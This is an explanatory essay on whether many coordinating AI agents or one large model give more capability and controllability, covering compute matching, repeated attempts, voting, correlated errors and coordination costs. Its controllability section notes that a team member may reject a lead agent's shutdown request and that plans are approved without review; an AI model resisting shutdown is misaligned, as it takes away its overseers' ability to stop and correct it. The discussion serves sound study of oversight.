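# Are many coordinating AI agents more capable or more controllable than one large model?

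## One agent or many on the same compute budget

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reasons about a task, uses a tool such as a web search or a code editor, and chooses its next step based on the result. A developer with a fixed amount of compute for a hard task can give all of it to one agent or split it among several that divide the work, exchange messages and check one another. The arrangement that solves more problems with the same compute (capability) may not be the one that is easier for people to watch, steer and shut off (controllability).

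### Agents, histories and context windows

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 engineering post from the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop out. At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$, which begins as the task description. The model picks an action $a_t$, the environment returns an observation $o_t$, and the surrounding program appends both:

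$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

The model keeps no memory between steps. Beyond its training, its only information about the job is the history of earlier steps, which the program feeds back in each time. At the twentieth step, the model therefore processes the results of the first nineteen again.

Models read and write text in tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word. The number of tokens a model handles is the usual rough measure of how much computing it uses while running. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at one time, including instructions, tool results and its own reasoning. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to "working memory" and lists its size as one million tokens for current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and 200,000 for some older ones.

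When an agent's history outgrows its context window, some information has to be lost. One common remedy is compaction, where the model summarizes its history and continues from the summary. Recall also gets worse well before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* attributes this partly to models relating every token to every other, which makes $n^2$ pairs for $n$ tokens, and partly to training data that contains more short texts than long ones.

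A single agent is one loop that keeps the whole task in one history. It is still a single agent when it criticizes its own drafts, because it does so inside the same loop. It is also still one after compaction, although it then works from a summary, as a colleague taking over the job would. A team is two or more agents that work on one task with separate histories and share only what they send one another or store in a common place. For example, according to *Agent teams*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature of its programming tool Claude Code, a new team member receives the project's standing instructions and a written brief, but not the conversation that led to the brief.

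### Five arrangements

Kim and colleagues sort agent systems by which agents exchange text with each other. In the table below, $n$ is the number of agents and $k$ is the number of steps each agent takes, counted per round in systems that have rounds. An orchestrator runs $r$ rounds, peers discuss for $d$ rounds, and workers exchange messages for $p$ extra rounds. The formulas show how the number of model calls grows, and are not exact totals.

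| Arrangement | Who exchanges text | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody; one history holds everything | $k$ |
| Independent agents | Each agent sends its result to a final step that pools them | $nk + 1$ |
| Team under an orchestrator | The orchestrator with each worker; workers never contact one another | $rnk + r$ |
| Peers | Every agent with every other | $dnk + 1$ |
| Orchestrator plus peer messages | The orchestrator with each worker, and some workers with one another | $rnk + r + p$ |

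An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. With independent agents, performance depends heavily on how their outputs are pooled. Kim and colleagues join the outputs together without voting on or comparing them, so any gain comes from parallel search alone. A stricter method, called best-of-N, uses a verifier (a test, proof checker, model or person that judges whether a result is correct) to pick the right answer out of $N$ attempts.

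Some products fit more than one row. Claude Code's agent teams, for example, combine an orchestrator with peers. A lead session creates the tasks, but members can also claim the next free task and message one another by name.

A swarm is a large team of agents that mostly choose their own work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a swarm of 45 agents. Each had its own virtual machine, access to a shared forum and the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each flaw was real and new.

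### A market report from twenty documents

Suppose somebody wants a market report based on twenty documents of 15,000 tokens each, 300,000 tokens in all.

A single agent reads the twenty documents one after another. If its context window holds a million tokens, the full text of all twenty is still in its history when it starts to write. With a window of 200,000, it would have to compact its history around the thirteenth document. Suppose document 3 counts sales by calendar year and document 17 by financial year. With the larger window, both tables are still in the agent's context, so it has a chance to notice the mismatch, though it has to find two lines in a very long text.

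The same job could instead go to an orchestrator with four workers, modeled on Anthropic's research system. The orchestrator makes a plan and saves it outside its context window. It writes each worker a brief with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the assignment. Each worker reads five documents, totaling 75,000 tokens, and returns a summary, which Anthropic says is often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long. The orchestrator reads the four summaries, sends out a second round of assignments if anything is missing, and writes the report. A final agent matches the report's claims to their sources.

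The workers read at the same time, and the orchestrator's history stays short. But one worker read document 3 and another read document 17, neither saw the other's table, and the orchestrator opened neither document. Unless one of the workers mentioned the accounting year in a summary, the report will compare figures that aren't comparable. Every handoff, meaning any transfer of work or information from one agent to another, carries this risk.

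### Three questions inside "one or many"

People tend to discuss "one agent or many" as a single question, and it runs together at least three.

A larger model costs more per token, so the same money pays for either one agent on the larger model or several copies of a smaller one. This is true whether or not the copies communicate.

A budget of a million tokens for a given model could go to one long run or to ten runs of 100,000. The long run can build on what it found earlier, but it can also follow an early mistake until the budget is gone. The short runs each start fresh, which helps only if a verifier can identify which of them succeeded.

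Measuring the effect of teamwork requires keeping the model, the number of agents and the budget fixed and varying only whether the agents communicate. Ten agents with a shared forum may well solve more problems than one agent simply because they make ten attempts, so the fair comparison is with ten agents that have no forum.

Published comparisons often change several factors at once. Anthropic compared its research system, in which Claude Opus 4 directed smaller Claude Sonnet 4 workers, with a single Opus 4 agent, so the models, the amount of text processed and the arrangement all differed. Its comparison of a swarm of 45 agents with independent agents is closer to the right test, but the engineers told the independent agents where to look and let the swarm look anywhere. Kim and colleagues used the same tools and task prompts throughout, which makes their comparison cleaner. Their independent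 agents can be compared with a single agent to isolate the effect of parallel work, and with the communicating teams to isolate the effect of communication.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew an early version of these distinctions in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far more intelligent. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains, according to the definition that EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* takes from the book. Bostrom thought each kind was best suited to different tasks, though any of them could eventually build the others. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, argues that a fast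 single mind should manage anything a comparable collective can, since the collective needs tasks that can be divided and has more communication overhead. The guide offers the counterexample that groups often bring together different knowledge and approaches, but adds that one fast mind could also vary its approach over time.

### Matching tokens, time and money

A matched budget is a comparison in which both sides may spend the same total resource, usually tokens. Take a budget of 60 model calls. A single agent gets 60 steps in a row and four independent agents get about 15 each. If an orchestrator runs three rounds with four workers, each worker gets only about five steps per round, before counting the orchestrator's own calls. Some of those steps go to coordination overhead, the time and tokens that a team spends on dividing, explaining, waiting and merging. (Software managers know a human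 version as Brooks's law, that adding people to a late project makes it later.)

Researchers match compute budgets in different ways. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps, although a step with a long history uses more compute than a step with a short one. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) matches "thinking tokens", the tokens of intermediate reasoning, and leaves out prompts and final answers. Copying a briefing into the prompts of ten agents therefore adds nothing to the measured compute, which seems to favor multi-agent systems.

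The market report shows how much the measures can differ. If the single agent opens one document per step, it processes 15,000 tokens in the first step, 30,000 in the second, and so on up to 300,000, for a total of 3.15 million. If each of the four workers opens the five documents in its share and two others for context, the workers open 28 documents instead of 20 but process only 1.68 million tokens, about half as many. They also finish sooner, after seven reading steps instead of twenty.

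The single agent's reading costs less, however, because providers store text that a model has already processed and charge much less for using it again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens of new input and $0.20 per million tokens of stored text. Anthropic charges 25% more than the input price for new text that it stores for five minutes. At those rates, the single agent's reading costs about $3.57 and the team's about $4.45, because the team reads 420,000 tokens of new text and the single agent reads 300,000. These figures exclude the text the agents write. Without the extra documents, the team's reading would have cost about $3.12.

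The amount of computing per token varies between models of different sizes. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists output from Claude Haiku 4.5, its cheapest listed model, at $5 per million tokens and output from Fable 5.2 at $40. Ten Haiku agents that write 60,000 tokens each cost $3 and produce six times as much text as one Fable agent that writes 100,000 tokens for $4. Batch processing halves the Haiku cost for work that can wait.

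Users can also pay for more speed without adding agents. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Opus 5.5 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price for the same tokens. In a team of agents, an orchestrator that needs every worker's summary has to wait for the slowest worker.

### What counts as capable and what counts as controllable

The usual measure of capability is the success rate, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system completes. It can miss what matters most in research, which is the hardest problem a system can solve. A system that completes nine tasks in ten, all of them easy, scores higher than one that completes six in ten, including a problem nobody had solved before. The third measure is time to a solution. A team of agents can look much better on time than on success rate if the work can be divided and someone will pay for the extra tokens.

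Controllability is how well people can observe, direct, correct and stop a system while it works.

Observing a system means seeing what it is doing, and ideally why. A single agent leaves one record, which may be very long, while a team leaves one for each member plus the messages between them. Someone still has to read these records, even though Claude Code lets a user open any member's transcript.

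Directing means setting the goal and its limits, and changing them midway. The user of an agent team can instruct the lead or message any member directly. In the research system Anthropic described in 2025, the orchestrator could not steer its workers once they had started, and it waited for the whole batch to return.

Correcting an error requires finding it and undoing its effects, which is harder once a wrong figure has entered several agents' histories. Checkpoints help if someone reviews the work. In planning mode, a member of an agent team submits its plan for approval before changing anything, but Anthropic notes that the software approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without review by the lead. The member's later edits and commands are still subject to the ordinary permission rules.

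Stopping a system means ending all or part of it promptly, with the work in a known state. A Claude Code user can stop a selected team member with a single key, but the lead can only send a shutdown request, which the member may reject with an explanation.

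## Independent attempts, and when a larger model is the better purchase

The simplest way to use many agents is to give each the same task and have them work independently. This avoids coordination overhead, and a team of coordinating agents has to outperform this baseline to justify the overhead of communicating.

### What repeated attempts buy

Suppose one attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, and so fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts don't affect one another, the chance that all $N$ of them fail is $(1-p)^N$, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

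$$1-(1-p)^N$$

This is the success rate of best-of-N if the verifier always recognizes a correct answer when there is one. Researchers call its average over a set of tasks "coverage", meaning the share of tasks on which at least one attempt is correct, even if no one can tell which attempt that is.

With $p = 0.02$, a single attempt nearly always fails, ten attempts succeed 18% of the time, and a hundred succeed 87% of the time. Every 34 further attempts halve the remaining chance of failure.

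Tasks in a real set rarely all have the same $p$. Suppose that $p$ is 0.04 on half the tasks and zero on the other half. The average is still 0.02, so a test with one attempt per task would give the same score. But a hundred attempts per task now solve 98% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% overall, and no number of attempts can raise the total above 50%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that for a given average success rate, any variation in difficulty reduces the gain from repeated attempts. They also show that with a common kind of variation, halving the failures requires multiplying the number of attempts by a constant, instead of adding a constant number of attempts.

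*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) shows both the gains and the limits of repeated attempts. It tested models with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and requests from software projects, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. The eight models of the older Pythia family solved none of those problems, even with 10,000 attempts. For these models, $p$ was either zero or too small for repeated attempts to be practical.

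### When nothing can check the answer

Those programming results rely on test suites that mark each attempt right or wrong. Proof checkers do the same for formal mathematics. A developer with a new bug report usually has no test yet to confirm a fix, and most questions outside code and mathematics have no automatic check. The usual substitute is a majority vote among the attempts.

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. An odd number $N$ of voters choose between two answers, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

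$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

If $p$ is above one half, this sum rises toward 1 as the jury grows. At $p = 0.6$, a jury of 11 is right 75% of the time and a jury of 101 about 98% of the time. If $p$ is below one half, the sum falls toward zero. At $p = 0.4$, the same two juries are right 25% and 2% of the time, which is worse than a single juror's 40%.

When an open question has more than two possible answers, the vote goes to the most common one. A right answer with 30% of the votes can still win if the wrong answers are scattered, but it loses if one tempting wrong answer gets 40%. In that case, at least one of ten attempts is right 97% of the time. Running more attempts raises this chance, called coverage, but lowers accuracy because the wrong answer becomes more likely to win the vote.

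Bay and Yearick measured the gap on 500 competition mathematics problems, using 256 recorded attempts per problem by a Llama model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). One attempt was right about 27% of the time. The vote reached 45% after about 64 attempts and then hardly changed, while coverage rose to 88%. Voting helped on average, but it picked the right answer for only about half of the problems that the model solved at least once.

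More attempts don't fix this. Brown and colleagues used a hundred times as much computing to go from 100 to 10,000 attempts on competition mathematics with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of answers picked by voting or by a second model's scores rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%.

The same thing happens with agents that operate a computer screen. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested four models on finding the right place to click. At least one of eight attempts was right 5 to 11 percentage points more often than the model's default answer. But often only one or two of the eight attempts found the right location, so choosing a location by agreement among the attempts missed it.

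### Why copies of one model fail together

The formulas above assume independent attempts, but copies of one model are independent only in that each makes its own random draws. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions on the same problems and found that a problem's success rate barely changed between sessions, beyond sampling noise. But every copy draws from the same distribution, with the same $p$ and the same most likely wrong answer. One copy's failure is therefore evidence that the task is hard for this model and that the next copy will fail too.

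In August 2026, Anthropic described how strong these shared preferences are. In an early version of an experiment, 30 agents started building a game together at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, each agent was told to create something impressive, and over half built either ray tracers (programs that draw images by simulating light) or compilers that can compile themselves. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. Agents given complete freedom to write short fiction repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

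Anthropic's explanation is that individual agents are "low variance". Agents differ only in their underlying model, surrounding software and context, so agents that share all three will mostly do the same thing, even when they have a huge range of options.

One measure of this is the effective number of answers, $1/\sum_a q_a^2$, where $q_a$ is the share of agents that chose answer $a$. It equals the number of agents if they all choose different answers. In the branch-name example it is about 2.7, even if the other twelve agents all chose different names. A shared branch name is only a nuisance, but if the agents had been choosing ways to attack a hard problem, the developer would have paid for thirty attempts and explored fewer than three approaches in any depth. Bay and Yearick found the same narrowing in their mathematics data, where 256 attempts at a problem typically amounted to about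 thirteen effective answers.

### Mixing models, prompts and information

Using different models reduces the overlap in errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they coincide. Three answers from a mix of models beat three from the best single model by 2.7 percentage points on average.

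A correlation of 0.42 is still a lot. For voters with an average error correlation of $\rho$, the survey statistician's formula for the number of independent votes that $N$ votes are worth is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

which never exceeds $1/\rho$. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.2, and even an unlimited supply of similar models would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%, and the best single judge managed 71.8% by itself. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on one item in eleven.

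*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, November 2026) suggests that choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Fifteen open models judged true and false claims, and their judgments were read from both their internal activity and their text. In one version of the internal readout, the error correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted barely fell, from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

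The arithmetic explains why. If two models accept false claims at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

$$e_1e_2+\rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A modest gain in accuracy therefore helps more than a fairly large gain in diversity, whether the models vote or one reviews the other's work.

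Diversity also lowers accuracy when it comes from weaker models. Chen tried every group of three from a pool of 15 models and took a majority vote. On the harder questions, the vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because two mediocre models can outvote a good one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and also found the majority less accurate than the best single model, at 84.3% against 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

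That 98.4% probably overstates the group's ability somewhat, because the questions were multiple choice and at least one of the 15 models may have picked the right option by luck. Chen tested this with 79 graduate-level science questions. At least one model answered each question correctly when given answer options. When the options were removed, every model failed on ten of the 79, so no vote or other method of choosing among their answers could have got those ten right.

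Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models and found that more accurate ones had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. For forecasts of future events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The models in both studies are now old, but newer measurements don't suggest that the correlation has gone away.

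Using different prompts is cheaper than using different models, but there is less evidence that it helps. Varied prompts produce a wider range of answers, which should help when a verifier is available. Bay and Yearick planned an experiment to test whether varied prompts also raise the limit on what voting can achieve, but left it for later work.

Giving agents different information seems the most promising of the three, because it can change $p$ itself. An agent that lacks the decisive document will fail however often it runs, while another that has it may succeed at once. Even a different starting point helps. In the mazes that *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) uses to train agents, every copy sees a room's doors in the same order, so copies with similar search habits walk the same corridors. Anthropic avoided this duplication in its search for security flaws by sending each independent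 agent to a different part of the code.

### The price at which a larger model wins

All this repetition competes with a simpler use of the money, which is to buy attempts from a better model. Suppose the larger model costs $c$ times as much per attempt and succeeds with probability $P$. A budget that pays for $N$ attempts by the smaller model pays for $N/c$ by the larger one. With a verifier, the larger model is the better purchase if $(1-P)^{N/c}$ is smaller than $(1-p)^N$, which simplifies to

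$$P > 1-(1-p)^c$$

The budget cancels out, so on a task with fixed success rates, the same model wins at every level of spending. If the smaller model's success rate is $p = 0.02$ and the larger model costs ten times as much per attempt, the larger model is the better purchase when its success rate $P$ is above about 18%. At $P = 0.3$, ten attempts by the larger model have a 97% chance of at least one success, compared with 87% for a hundred attempts by the smaller model at the same total cost. The smaller model would need 177 attempts to catch up.

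| Smaller model's success per attempt | Success the larger model must exceed at 4 times the cost | At 10 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 7.8% | 18.3% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 65.1% |
| 30% | 76.0% | 97.2% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 99.9% |

On tasks that the smaller model solves half the time, running it again is almost always the best option. On tasks that it almost never solves, the larger model is the better purchase if its success rate is higher by a larger factor than its price. If the smaller model never succeeds, the larger model is the better purchase as long as it sometimes does.

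The table leaves out the cost of checking. Suppose a person has to review every attempt, and a review costs nine times as much as an attempt by the smaller model. An attempt plus its review then costs 10 units with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. The price ratio is now 1.9, and the success rate the larger model has to exceed falls from 18% to under 4%, so expensive human review favors making fewer attempts with the larger model.

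Whether a verifier was available explains the apparent contradictions among experiments that trade model size for more attempts. Brown and colleagues compared Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using equal amounts of compute. The smaller model had higher coverage on two sets of word problems and one of formal proofs, while the larger one was nearly always ahead on competitive programming. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per problem by DeepSeek's cheaper model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

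Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, tested slightly newer Llama models of the same two sizes and got the opposite result. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the smaller model stayed below 53% with every method they tried, including votes, self-correction and debate. A single attempt by the larger model scored 64.3% and used less computing than the most elaborate of those methods. The benchmarks differ, but the difference in measures probably matters more. Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, whereas Wunderlich and colleagues counted only the system's final answer.

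### Training a larger model or running a smaller one more

A company that trains its own models has another way to spend the money, because a smaller model is also cheaper to train. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, worked out the exchange rate. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text, and running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it processes. A model with $M$ times the parameters therefore costs $M$ times as much on both counts, if the training text stays the same. Let $T$ be the number of training tokens and $G$ the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime. For the same total, the developer of the smaller model can multiply its running compute by

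$$M+\frac{3T}{G}(M-1)$$

Snell and colleagues compared a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family with one about 14 times larger. If the models generate 0.16 times as many tokens as they were trained on, the smaller one can use roughly 260 times its normal running compute under the formula. If they generate 22 times as many, the factor is only about 16, because training is then a small share of total compute.

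The results depended on both this ratio and the difficulty of the questions. On easy and medium competition mathematics, or with light use, extra attempts and revisions by the smaller model generally beat the larger model. On the hardest questions, extra computing helped very little and the larger model won. It also tended to win under heavy use. The comparison somewhat favors the smaller model, because Snell and colleagues had trained it specially to revise its answers, had trained a separate model to score them, and didn't count the computing used to estimate each question's difficulty (2,048 attempts per question).

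Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, chose the model's size, the amount of training text and the number of attempts together. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. They predicted that if the developer knows users will run the model many times per question, the best choice is a much smaller model trained on far more text per parameter. They confirmed this by training such models, but all of them had fewer than a billion parameters. They also measured success by coverage again, so a smaller model could easily be the wrong choice for a product without a verifier.

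More attempts can also make up for a smaller model only up to a point. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a study of models that predict how road traffic will move, found that each model size was the best choice only within a range of running compute. Above that range, more samples added little, and a larger model made better use of the same compute. We would expect this from the 49% example, because a model eventually runs out of tasks on which its $p$ is above zero.

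### Prices in late 2026

The gap between large and small commercial models has narrowed so much that the choice between them is often close. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs models through a set of benchmarks and reports a combined score and an average cost per task. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reports that OpenAI's smaller model GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point below its larger GPT-6 Astra that September, at $0.72 per task instead of $3.26. By mid-November the next version, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A user can therefore run GPT-6.2 Sol six times for the price of one attempt by GPT-6 Astra. If both models succeed 30% of the time on a task with a verifier, those six attempts raise the success rate to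 88%.

The comparison with the current large model is closer. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, four times the price of GPT-6.2 Sol, and scores roughly five points higher. If the two use similar numbers of tokens, the middle column of the table applies. On a programming task with good tests that Sol solves one time in ten, Astra would have to succeed more than 34% of the time to be worth the price. The benchmark score doesn't show whether it would. A five-point lead may mean slightly better odds on everything, which would favor more attempts with Sol, or a first chance at problems that Sol never solves, which would favor Astra. OpenAI recommends Astra for "your hardest projects" and Sol for everyday work, which roughly matches the formula.

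A buyer who doesn't know $p$ in advance can start with the smaller model and pay for the larger one only when the smaller model's answers look doubtful. Chen tested this with GPT-5-nano and Claude Opus 4.8, using disagreement among five answers from the smaller model as the sign of doubt. This method was 12 percentage points more accurate than spending the same money on a random mix of the two models. When Chen added noise to the disagreement signal until it was barely better than chance, the advantage shrank to about one point.

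## How coordination loses time and information

Agents that divide a task have to wait for one another and exchange messages, unlike agents that each attempt the whole task independently. An agent may sit idle until another finishes the step before it, and it then usually receives a short message about work it didn't see.

### Steps that have to wait

The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a job that can't be split limits how much extra processors help. Suppose a fraction $s$ of a job has to run one step at a time and the rest divides evenly among $N$ agents. If one agent needs one unit of time for the whole job, $N$ agents need $s$ for the first part and $(1-s)/N$ for the second. They are therefore faster by a factor of

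$$S=\frac{1}{s+\frac{1-s}{N}}$$

If a tenth of the work is serial ($s = 0.1$), ten agents finish 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred finish 9.2 times as fast. The speedup never exceeds 10, however many agents are added, because the serial part still takes the same amount of time.

Amdahl's law overstates how much a team speeds up a job, because it assumes that coordination takes no time. Suppose a tenth of the job can't be divided, and briefing each agent and merging its work adds a thousandth of the job's original duration. With $N$ agents, the job then takes $0.1 + 0.9/N + 0.001N$ of its original duration. This is lowest at 30 agents, where the speedup is about 6. With 100 agents, the speedup is only 4.8. When coordination time grows with the team, the speedup therefore peaks and then falls as agents are added, instead of leveling off as Amdahl's law predicts.

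Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each agent in the swarm therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so in theory the swarm could finish in half the time. Amdahl's law gives the same speedup for four agents if a third of the job has to be done in sequence. But agents spend no tokens while they wait, so the doubled total can't come from waiting, though it could come from duplicated work and messages between agents.

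Shared tools can add unplanned steps that agents must take one at a time. Git, which tracks changes to code, and Cargo, which builds programs written in Rust, use locks that make other processes wait. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes these locks as a bottleneck for hundreds of agents working at once at the coding company Cursor.

A single serial fraction is a crude description of most work, though. It is more accurate to draw the task as a graph, with an arrow from each step to the steps that need its result. Let $T_1$ be the time one agent needs for all the steps and $T_\infty$ the time for the longest chain of dependent steps. Then $N$ agents need at least $T_1/N$ and at least $T_\infty$. The mathematician Ronald Graham showed in the 1960s that if no agent idles while a step is ready, they need at most

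$$T_\infty+\frac{T_1-T_\infty}{N}$$

This is Amdahl's formula again, with the longest chain's share of the work, $s = T_\infty/T_1$, as the serial fraction. The formula now gives the minimum speedup a well-run team will achieve if coordination adds no overhead.

Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates agents working through graphs of this kind. A typical graph has about 723 steps in 17 layers, with most steps in the first half. A step becomes ready only when everything it builds on is finished. The work each step requires rises steadily from 1 unit in the first layer to 10 in the last. Whenever an agent runs out of ready steps, a coordinator starts a new agent on one that is ready.

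With those settings, a chain from the first layer to the last takes 93.5 units of work and all the steps together take roughly 3,000, so the longest chain is about 3% of the work. By Graham's bounds, ten agents would finish 8 to 10 times as fast as one, and a hundred would finish about 25 to 32 times as fast.

The two goals that Chai scores are finishing every step and finding the best single result along the way. In graphs of this size, the best result is typically 94% of the way down. Many agents can clear the wide early layers quickly, but they still have to work down a long chain to reach that result.

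The simulations make strong assumptions. Apart from random variation, the time a step takes depends only on its layer. Each step changes an earlier result by a random amount, and improvements get rarer with depth. About five variants in six beat their parent near the start, compared with one in three in the last layer. Chai fitted the shape of the graphs to just two real searches, one for a way to train a language model and one for a way to train an image generator. So the results apply best to research by trial and error. A software project could have a very different graph, and its developers often learn only halfway through that one step depended on another.

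### Handoffs that fail

Jha and colleagues analyze a task in which each of $N$ agents holds one piece of information and at least one agent has to collect them all. In their version, every agent has a private number and the team must return the complete sorted list. A transfer works only if the sender sends its number and the recipient reads it and records it correctly. If each transfer works with probability $q$, independently of the others, a given recipient ends up with everything with probability

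$$q^{N-1}$$

At $q = 0.9$, the recipient's chance of success is 73% in a team of four and 21% in a team of sixteen. For that chance to reach 90% in the larger team, each transfer would have to work 99.3% of the time. Sending everything twice would double the number of messages. If the two failures were independent, it would also raise $q$ to 0.99 and the recipient's chance in the larger team to 86%.

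The team also succeeds if some other member collects the full set. With $N$ possible recipients, the chance that at least one of them does so can't exceed

$$\min(1,\;Nq^{N-1})$$

At $q = 0.9$, the bound has no effect until the team reaches 35 agents. It then falls to 29% for 50 agents and 0.3% for 100.

For smaller teams, the result depends on whether agents share failures. As with voting, extra agents help much less when they do. If sixteen agents each send their number to everyone, and each delivery fails independently one time in ten, at least one agent gets the full set 97.5% of the time. If all deliveries work but each agent forgets to send one time in ten, everyone else is missing the same number when an agent forgets, and at least one agent gets the full set only 51% of the time.

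The opposite case is a search for something that any agent could find alone. One success is enough, so each additional agent raises the odds. Most projects combine the two cases. For example, the market report on twenty documents doesn't need every figure from every document, but the handoff about accounting years has to work.

### When every agent hears everything

If each of $N$ agents broadcasts once, the team makes $N(N-1)$ deliveries, which is 12 for four agents and 240 for sixteen. The same growth in pairs underlies Brooks's law. Each agent also has to fit $N-1$ messages into its context window alongside its own work and keep track of who has reported. Jha and colleagues count 8 possible combinations of teammates who have reported for an agent in a team of four and 32,768 in a team of sixteen, so agents need a general rule, such as waiting for $N-1$ different senders.

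Full sharing can also make agents settle on one solution too early, a problem that token counts don't measure. In *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely*, Bakker (2026) gave swarms of 32 coding agents a hard optimization problem and varied only whose attempts and scores each agent could see. When everyone saw everything, the agents copied the best program in view. More than half of them converged on versions of a single program in about half the time this took in sparse networks, where each agent saw three or six others. That program was only slightly ahead when the swarm settled on it, so small early differences probably determined which program the agents adopted.

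The fully connected swarms then stalled. After that, the sparse networks improved 5 to 16 times more than the fully connected ones on a test set that the agents couldn't see. The exact ratios are uncertain because Bakker ran each condition only three or four times, since each run had 32 agents writing about a million tokens each. A smaller set of runs with a different model and problem showed the same pattern.

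### What a summary leaves out

Even a handoff that works delivers less than the sender had. Information theory has a precise version of this, the data processing inequality. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, $C$ everything that a single agent could read, and $M$ the messages from which a team's last agent writes its answer. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. If the team produces $M$ from $C$ alone, then

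$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M)$$

This is because anyone who has $C$ could write the same messages and then do whatever the team's last agent does with them. So the lowest error rate achievable from $C$ is no higher than the lowest achievable from $M$. In the market report, $C$ is the twenty documents and $M$ is the four summaries. If the summaries leave out the accounting years, the orchestrator can't recover them by reasoning for longer.

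In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela use this inequality to argue that a single agent should do at least as well as a team with the same thinking budget, and in their experiments it mostly did. But the inequality compares the best possible use of $C$ with the best possible use of $M$, so the argument applies to a real model only if that model uses its context perfectly.

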